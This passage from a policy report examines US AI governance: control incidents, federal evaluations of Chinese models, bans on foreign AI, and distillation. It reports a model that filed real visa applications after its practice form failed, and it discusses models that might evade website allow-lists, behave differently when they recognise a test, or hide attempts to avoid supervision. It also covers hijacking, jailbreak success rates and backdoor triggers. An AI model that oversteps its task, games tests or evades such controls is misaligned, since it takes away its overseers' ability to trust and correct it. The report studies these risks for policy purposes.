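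The researchers also found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Newer models may do better. An unreliable agent is usually still under control, since people can correct or stop it, but its unreliability can make loss of control harder to notice. Someone supervising an erratic agent may dismiss a deliberate attempt to avoid supervision as one more mistake.

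Part of the dispute is about the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. Anthropic argued that the definition does not fit an agent acting with permission, because it refers to events "without lawful authority" that endanger information or computer systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam reported that Microsoft made a similar point but also wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks.

However, the definition has a second part, which NIST, NSA and CISA quoted in their October guidance. It covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. If a company forbade its agents to send messages through calendar invitations, an agent that did so would therefore cause a cybersecurity incident. This weakens Anthropic's argument, but only for actions that someone has thought to prohibit. The agencies' definition of a control incident also includes violations of "implicit" policies,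 so an operator can report an action as an incident without having predicted it, though people may disagree about what the implicit policy was.

### Twenty visa applications

The two positions can be compared by applying them to a real incident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

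Anthropic could have stopped the applications with an ordinary security control, by limiting the model to a list of approved websites that did not include the State Department's. The agencies recommended such a list in their October guidance. It would have worked without anyone knowing why the model looked for the real form, which is a strong argument for extending existing security methods.

Security tests that assume an attacker would probably not have predicted the incident. In a typical hijacking test, the tester hides a hostile instruction and checks whether the agent follows it. The model could have passed every such test and still filed the applications, because nobody gave it a hostile instruction in May or August. The State Department would have had little reason to suspect an intrusion, because people are supposed to submit forms on its website. Since the model filed applications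 in both months, Anthropic may not have noticed the first ones in time to prevent the rest.

To find this behavior in advance, a tester could break the practice form on purpose and count how often the model looks for the real one. If it does so in one run out of 50, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Ten runs would give the tester only an 18% chance of seeing the behavior, and a 95% chance would require about 150. This tests for accidents, which none of the six tasks Lutnick gave the center clearly covers. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model recognized the test and left the real form alone, even 1,000 runs might not reveal the behavior.

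The incident fits the agencies' definition of a control incident because the model went beyond its task without being told to. It was not a full loss of control, because people could still stop the model and the applications had no effect.

The incident would have been more serious if Anthropic had blocked the State Department's website and the model had submitted the form through an approved site that forwards web traffic. The model would then have been defeating a security measure much as an intruder might. Security methods could still help, but engineers would have to test the block against the model itself. The agencies' guidance advises developers to have both people and AI systems try to defeat control measures before relying on them.

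The case supports the security side on how to contain an agent, because a list of approved websites can keep a model off other sites regardless of why it tries to reach them. It supports Anthropic's side on how to test one, because engineers who expect only outside attackers may not think to check whether the model can get around the list.

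## Federal tests of Chinese AI models

In 2025 the federal government began to treat a model's country of origin as a risk, in addition to risks that a model from any country could pose, such as an agent filing visa applications nobody requested. Evaluations of Chinese models became the center's most visible work. NIST's 2024 list of generative AI risks had included outside data and software whose origin can't be traced. The origin of a Chinese model is known, but officials worry about the Chinese government's power over the company that made it.

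In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the widely used model R1, of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. It also accused DeepSeek of covertly shaping its answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The first accusation concerns DeepSeek's online service and does not apply to people who download the model's weights and run them on their own computers. The second could apply to both uses.

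### Four questions about foreign models

The two tasks on foreign AI that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the center in June 2025 contain four separate questions:

- **Backdoors and covert behavior:** does the model have a hidden feature that someone could use against the people running it?
- **Malign foreign influence:** does it promote a foreign government's views?
- **Capability:** how good is it compared with American models?
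- **Adoption:** how many people use it?

Only the first two directly concern harm to users. Capability matters to security because a strong model can help a foreign military or a criminal, and adoption matters because a flaw in a popular model affects more people. But both also measure commercial competition, and an American company would want to know about them even if every Chinese model were harmless.

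In its July Action Plan, archived by AGORA, the White House more specifically asked the center to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It made this request while also telling NIST to delete references to misinformation from the AI Risk Management Framework.

The next part of the plan helps explain the request. The White House praised open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and wrote that they could become global standards in business and research. It wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". On this view, a free Chinese model with a political slant is a problem even if it has no security flaws.

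Some members of Congress were more worried about espionage. In an August letter to Lutnick (Office of Senator Young, 2025), senators asked the department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models such as R1, and for cases in which such models had passed American data to the Chinese military. They noted that Congress had funded a multibillion-dollar program to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, because it could contain backdoors. The comparison is imperfect because network equipment routinely carries other people's data, while model weights cannot send data anywhere until someone connects them to other software. But companies do make such connections when they build agents.

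### DeepSeek against four American models

The center published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them to measure performance. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the center had built with universities and federal agencies.

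The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more of them. CAISI published scores for most of the same models in December, and a selection shows how much the gap depends on the subject (figures are percentages of tasks solved):

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
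|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The result also depends on which American model V3.1 is compared with. V3.1 was 33 points behind GPT-5 on Cybench but only 7 behind Opus 4, and it beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. For many users, the most relevant comparison is with gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers can't download GPT-5, so it would be choosing between models like gpt-oss and V3.1. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table and lost on the two cyber ones.

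The center's choice is defensible, because Lutnick had asked about the state of international competition, and comparing the best model on each side is the natural way to measure that. The comparison is less useful for choosing a model.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

The center tested agent hijacking by running the models as agents in a simulated environment and giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

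The problem was common in DeepSeek's models, which the ratio of 12 alone does not show. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for American models. That is a ratio of about nine, so the figures probably come from one part of the test. V3.1 did worse in at least one case, sending phishing emails 48% of the time, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

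Being easy to hijack is an ordinary weakness. Nothing in the published results suggests that DeepSeek introduced it on purpose, and the center had just helped OpenAI fix flaws that exposed OpenAI's agents to hijacking. A company deciding whether to let V3.1 read its email has good reason to care about the result, and would have the same reason if the model were American.

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The most likely explanation is again that the developer had put less work into the model's safeguards.

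The comparison may be unfair, because most American models run on their developers' servers behind extra filters, while a downloaded model has only the behavior it learned in training. The center explained its approach most fully the following summer, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tests American models through online services, but downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers without adding filters, as someone hosting the model would. It acknowledged that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

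That is a reasonable answer for a business that hosts its own model, but the results then have little bearing on people who use DeepSeek's app. The center also pointed out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse, whatever its jailbreak score. A low score would therefore be less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

### Censorship and party narratives

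The center tested the models for political slant with 190 free-response questions on politically sensitive subjects, Daily Security Review reported. Testers counted how often the answers contained inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's account. NIST reported that answers from DeepSeek's models contained four times as many of these claims as answers from the American models.

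Ticong reported lower rates than that headline suggests: 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2% to 3% for American models. Testers also found the slant when they ran the downloaded weights themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot fully explain it, and the model must have acquired it in training.

The finding shows a political slant but not whether anyone intended it. A model trained on text written under censorship will pick up some of the censors' views even if its developer does nothing more. The House committee's point about Chinese law suggests a more deliberate cause, since a company that must give approved answers has to train its model to give them. Both causes probably contribute. The slant is the only finding in the evaluation that depends on the model being Chinese.

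To test for slant, somebody at the center had to decide which claims were inaccurate, and the administration objects when officials make that kind of decision about American speech. Many of these decisions are easy because there is plenty of evidence about what happened. But the test is limited because the center asked only about subjects on which the Chinese government has a preferred answer. American models will almost always look more neutral on such a test, which can't show whether they have slants of their own.

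### Cost, adoption and Lutnick's conclusion

The center found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance on the 13 performance benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini. Comparing the costs of models with similar ability is sensible, since a low price is little use if the model fails most tasks. But the center had only four American models to choose from, so the result depends heavily on one pair.

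The center measured adoption by counting downloads from model-sharing platforms. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one copy may serve thousands of people and another may never run. Cost and adoption figures do not show whether a model has weaknesses, hidden design features or a slant.

Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a narrower claim: three models were less capable and less secure than the best American ones in September 2025. In the same announcement, NIST described the center as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Because the center has that role and Lutnick presented its findings as a national victory, it has to expect doubts about its choice of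 tests. The best way to judge those doubts is to see what the center reported when Chinese models did better.

### What changed in the later evaluations

| Published | Model | What the center tested | Result on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Performance, hijacking, jailbreaking, censorship, cost, adoption | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark |
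| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship, adoption | A modest improvement on V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance, cost | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Performance, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | Similar to an American model six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber abilities | Well behind the leading American models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber abilities | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

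The second evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released before Kimi K3. The center changed its censorship test to use more questions and give each model a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that its answers matched. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the slant.

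CAISI warned that these scores are not comparable with the September ones. R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese, roughly double the rate that Ticong had reported for DeepSeek. The same model scored differently because the questions had changed. Such scores are good for ranking models that answer the same questions but poor for tracking a trend.

The adoption figures were less alarming than in September. A month after its release, Kimi had only 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the Chinese model that had caused the concern.

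The December evaluation appears to be the last in which the center published a censorship test. The White House had asked for this kind of test, but the 2026 evaluations cover capability, cost and security.

### Measuring the gap in months

In April 2026, when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used a new method for combining benchmarks, which it adapted from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

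pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Because the formula accounts for the difficulty of each task, the center can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. The center estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

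The center measured the gap in months by finding the American model closest to V4 in ability, which was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched American models only about two months old. The center said it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were also "held-out", meaning their tasks, like DualChem's questions, were not public. On one of these, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public science test, the scores were 90% and 96%.

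The center committed to its list of tests in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it picks flattering ones. The list may still have been unbalanced from the start, and outsiders cannot check the programming test, which the center built itself.

The center compared the cost of V4 with that of American models. It excluded every American model that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

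The list prices explain some of that range. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input to V4, 1.45 cents for input it had already stored, and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged 75 cents, 7.5 cents and $4.50 respectively for GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads a million stored ones and writes 20,000 would cost about 17 cents with V4 and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarizing a new 50,000-token document in 5,000 tokens would cost about 10 cents with V4 and 6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. People who run V4 on their own machines do not pay these prices, and their main expense is the hardware.

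### Security results in the summer of 2026

The center tested hijacking again when it evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and got a different result. It tried 31 publicly available attacks with four aims, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents. It used the best attack it could find for each model, as a real attacker would. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept devising new attacks took longer to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but American closed models resisted it for even longer.

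CAISI did not repeat the 2025 test exactly, and GLM-5.2 and R1 come from different companies. Still, the result fits the view that DeepSeek's problem was an ordinary weakness that a Chinese developer can reduce. It fits less well with Lutnick's claim that such weaknesses show the danger of foreign AI as such.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the center's openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It seems to have responded more to hostile wording than to the task itself. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured the model's willingness to answer and the detail of its answers, not their accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the answers would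 help anyone.

Six days after publishing that report, the center and its British counterpart released their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. They tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models, which were not named, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

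K3's gap also depends on which American models it is compared with. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38% on the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. K3 was therefore far behind the unnamed leaders but fairly close to a strong American model sold to the public. Small differences between scores in the two reports are unreliable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

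In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these comparisons to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use those versions. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal who cannot get past an American company's filters might get more help from the Chinese model, even though it is weaker.

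Members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on particular systems. On 17 September, the center released an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so someone else needs to check the comparison, but the center had found similar gaps in GLM-5.2 and K3.

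The developer chose to release a model this capable with weak safeguards. Weak safeguards differ from a backdoor because they let the model give the same help to everyone, including people who want to attack Chinese companies. Fasano and colleagues noted that defenders can use the model too.

British results help check the American ones because the British institute has no duty to promote American companies. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 four to seven months behind the closed models they matched, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The center had found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to an American model about four months older. Although the two institutes work together and share some methods, their agreement makes it unlikely that the center invented or greatly exaggerated the American lead.

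### The missing backdoor test

The center appears not to have reported a backdoor in any Chinese model or published a test designed to find one. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation does not mention backdoors, and none of the benchmarks listed in the GLM-5.2 report covers them. The senators' question from August 2025 therefore has no public answer, although the center or an intelligence agency may have investigated it in secret.

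The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that advises on computer security, writes in *DeepSeek* that researchers found what looks like an intentionally hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with direct links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. Model weights do not contain such links, so the claim is probably about the software of DeepSeek's online service, which the center did not test.

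A backdoor in the weights would be very hard to find by asking the model questions. If the trigger were a four-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a billion tries would cover only one in ten million of them. More promising methods start from a guess about the backdoor's purpose. For example, a tester could ask a model to write the same program many times for a toy shop and for a military supplier, then compare the number of security flaws. Researchers could also look for unusual activity inside the model, which is one use for the interpretability program in the Action Plan.

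Even a positive result might be ambiguous, because the developer could have deliberately caused any extra flaws in the military supplier's program, or the model could have picked up an odd association from its training data. An intelligence service that wanted to hide its work would prefer a flaw that looks like a mistake. The service might not need to add a flaw, given how easily R1-0528 followed a stranger's instructions.

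NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among the things the center will assess, but it now uses "SI systems" instead of "AI systems".

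## Laws and bans on AI from foreign adversaries

Bans on AI models come from Congress and from departments with power over federal purchasing, and they mostly depend on who made the model. The center's evaluations of Chinese models do not oblige anyone to stop using those models. By December 2026, federal rules kept DeepSeek out of almost the whole executive branch, but an ordinary American company could still use any Chinese model.

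### Who counts as a foreign adversary

The Commerce Department regulation *Determination of foreign adversaries* (eCFR) applies the term "foreign adversary" to foreign governments and persons whose conduct has been "significantly adverse" to US national security or the safety of Americans, either over a long period or in serious instances. The commerce secretary decides who qualifies, using intelligence assessments and national strategies. In August 2026 the list consisted of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The secretary can change the list without notice or public comment.

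The list identifies the foreign adversaries covered by rules based on a 2019 executive order, but it does not itself ban anything. When the order was issued, officials were mainly worried about telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei. Under the rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the secretary can review the purchase, import, installation or use of "information and communications technology", including connected software applications, if its designer, developer, manufacturer or supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The secretary then has to determine whether the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

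DeepSeek's phone app easily fits this description. Downloaded model weights are a less obvious case, but the wording is probably broad enough to cover them, because they are software from a company under Chinese jurisdiction and running them is a form of use. The department appears not to have tested this wording on an AI model.

Congress uses a shorter list of "covered nations" in defense law: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An AI model from Cuba would therefore come from a foreign adversary under the Commerce Department's rules but not from a covered nation under the defense act.

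### The bans in force

Individual agencies issued the first bans. The Navy and NASA, among others, told their staff not to use DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared in January 2025. Each ban applied only to that agency's staff and devices. A 2025 Senate bill, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* (Congress Docket), would have required OMB to write common standards for removing DeepSeek's application and its successors. The bill covered the app and related services, so it might not have applied to a copy of the model's weights on an agency's own server.

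Congress went further in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA), which became law in December 2025. It gave the defense secretary 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any organization that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a contract with the department but can use it in unrelated work. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or mission-critical functions.

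In section 1532, Congress told the secretary only to "consider" guidance against AI from other companies that are based in the four covered nations, under their control or on certain federal lists, and only where the secretary finds a risk to national security. Contractors have to avoid these companies' models if the secretary issues the guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates the section by describing it as also prohibiting systems from the four nations.

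Congress told the intelligence agencies in section 6604 of the same act to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. The law firm Freshfields compared the act's AI bans with the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment and said contractors would have to investigate who developed and owns the AI they use.

Civilian agencies came last, under an order from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that was dated 24 July 2026 and that the department made public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order, which requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems. The Korea Times'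 *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may continue to use DeepSeek.

Mullin relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of an earlier ban on the Russian company Kaspersky. Under the act, a council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action. Homeland Security then issues orders for civilian systems, the defense secretary for military systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. The act does not require the supplier to come from a listed adversary. The first order, described in Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, named a Swiss company.

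### Bills that would go further

The House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would replace bans on one company with a general list of AI from foreign adversaries. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, introduced it in June 2025. The council that reviews suppliers would have 60 days to make the list, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it. Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* adds that the list would become public within 180 days and be updated every 180 days after that, and that agencies could make exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism if they gave written notice.

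Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member, offered the same list and ban as an amendment to the 2025 defense bill, but the final act included the narrower section 1532 instead. When Moolenaar welcomed the DeepSeek order in the Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he was still describing what his bill would do "if passed."

Two newer proposals deal with software built on Chinese models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar agencies from buying models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Defense Department to ban models associated with ten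 named companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (Z.ai). It would also cover "derivative models", which take much of their weights or training material from a banned model. Neither proposal was law in mid-October.

### What the Commerce Department has done

The department's best-known tool is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply with certain goods. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the government almost added DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi Jinping. Zhou found that by mid-October the department had not listed any Chinese developer for copying American models.

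A listing would have restricted sales to DeepSeek, not Americans' use of its models. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.2 model. In November the department restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't affect those already online. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls have to work before developers publish a model's weights, because developers lose control of the weights afterward.

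### A fine-tuned Chinese model on American servers

Suppose an American company downloads an open-weight Chinese model, trains it further on well-written government letters, and runs it on its own servers in Ohio. It sells agencies a service that drafts replies to letters from the public. No data goes to China. The rules that apply depend on which model the company started with and which agency is buying.

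| Instrument | Status | Service built on DeepSeek V4 | Service built on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | In force | Civilian agencies need an exception | No effect |
| Section 1532, DeepSeek ban | In force | Defense Department needs a waiver | No effect |
| Section 1532, wider guidance | At the defense secretary's discretion | Adds nothing | Ban if the guidance covers Zhipu |
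| Section 6604 | In force | Intelligence agencies must remove it | No effect |
| Commerce technology rules | In force, apparently unused against AI models | Possible restriction | Possible restriction |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Apparently not passed | Ban if the model is listed | Ban if the model is listed |
| China FIREWALL Act | Apparently not passed | Ban for agencies | Ban for agencies |
| Section 1651 of the 2027 Senate bill | Proposal as of October | Ban for the Defense Department | Ban for the Defense Department |

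Of these measures, the Homeland Security order most clearly covers a fine-tuned copy of V4, wherever the servers are, because the copy is a third-party product developed using DeepSeek's work.

Section 1532 is less clear, because it covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and the American company did some of the development. But fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the service would still mostly run what DeepSeek built. A cautious contractor would assume the ban applies. The Senate's proposed wording on derivative models would settle the question.

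A civilian agency can buy a service that uses GLM-5.2 unless its own policy forbids this. The agency must still apply the rules on political slant that cover language models from any country. If the service repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of a disputed event, it may violate the contract's truthfulness requirement, which the agency would discover from the service's answers.

An agency also has to know which model it is buying. If suppliers don't have to name the base model, an agency could break the DeepSeek ban without realizing it. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a contract clause the GSA drafted in early 2026 with new disclosure duties for AI suppliers. The GSA later softened the clause. Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether, which would be simpler than maintaining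 separate products for the government and other customers.

### Distillation and theft

Bans on Chinese models protect the American organizations that might use them, while a second group of federal measures is meant to keep American developers' models from being copied. One way to copy a model is distillation, or training another model on its answers. Distillation differs from stealing the model because the original's weights never leave its owner's servers. Congress addressed theft in the 2026 defense act, which, according to Lawfare, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

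Federal documents from 2026 also increasingly describe distillation as theft. In April the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI secrets through distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Trump's June order on covered frontier models made it federal policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

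The most detailed account is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using it maliciously, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' regional restrictions. On this account, the distillation is malicious largely because of how the companies got access and what they took, since the training method is the same as in legitimate research.

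Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies dated DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and said it helped train R1 and V3, but they listed GPT-5 among the copied models, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. They may have been counting later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also listed a version of gpt-oss among the models Moonshot distilled, although anyone can download gpt-oss without going through a reseller. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

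The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied answers less useful. Altering responses creates a safety problem when the suspicion is mistaken. Zhou reports that Anthropic's detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, up to 1,000 in a million honest accounts could still be flagged. A hospital among them might then receive worse advice without knowing why, whereas blocking its account would at least make the mistake visible.

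By mid-October the executive branch had not adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. David Sacks suggested that the companies' own defenses could reduce the need for immediate intervention.

### Origin or behavior

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China made the fullest argument for judging models by origin in a November report. Like the senators who wrote to Lutnick in 2025, they compared Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment. Carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee's warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. The committees argued that models will be harder to remove, because people can download, modify and rename them, then build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

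Part of this argument is about dependence on Chinese models. A company that tests a model's answers today still cannot know the license terms of the next version or whether Beijing will let foreigners have it. The committees said that some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The committees also warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. Whether a model's origin should outweigh a good test result depends largely on how much the test can find. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 models from one country has a backdoor. If a test finds 20% of backdoors, a model that passes still has about a 0.8% chance of having one, so the test hardly helps. If the test finds 95%, the chance falls to about 0.05%. Tests for backdoors are probably closer to the first case. Tests for hijacking and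 political slant are much more informative, because testers can observe the behavior directly.

The center's results are the best evidence against judging models by country of origin alone. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack in 2025, but none of the public attacks the center tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. A rule that applies to all Chinese models treats the two alike. A rule that names only DeepSeek won't cover the next developer with the same weakness, and neither rule would cover an equally weak American model.

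Rules based on a model's country of origin can also fail to prevent the harm that prompts them. The House committees cited breaches of South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from the banks' computers would not have stopped an attacker running it elsewhere. The danger came from the model's abilities and how easily anyone could get it.

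For sensitive government systems, a ban by origin is still reasonable, since a missed backdoor could be disastrous and agencies can usually afford an alternative. The case is weaker for private companies. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees themselves found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted.

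Congress is also considering a milder bill, which advanced in September 2026 and would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies would still decide which models to use, but they would need current, published evaluations to choose well.

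## The "Super Intelligence" order and accord of September 2026

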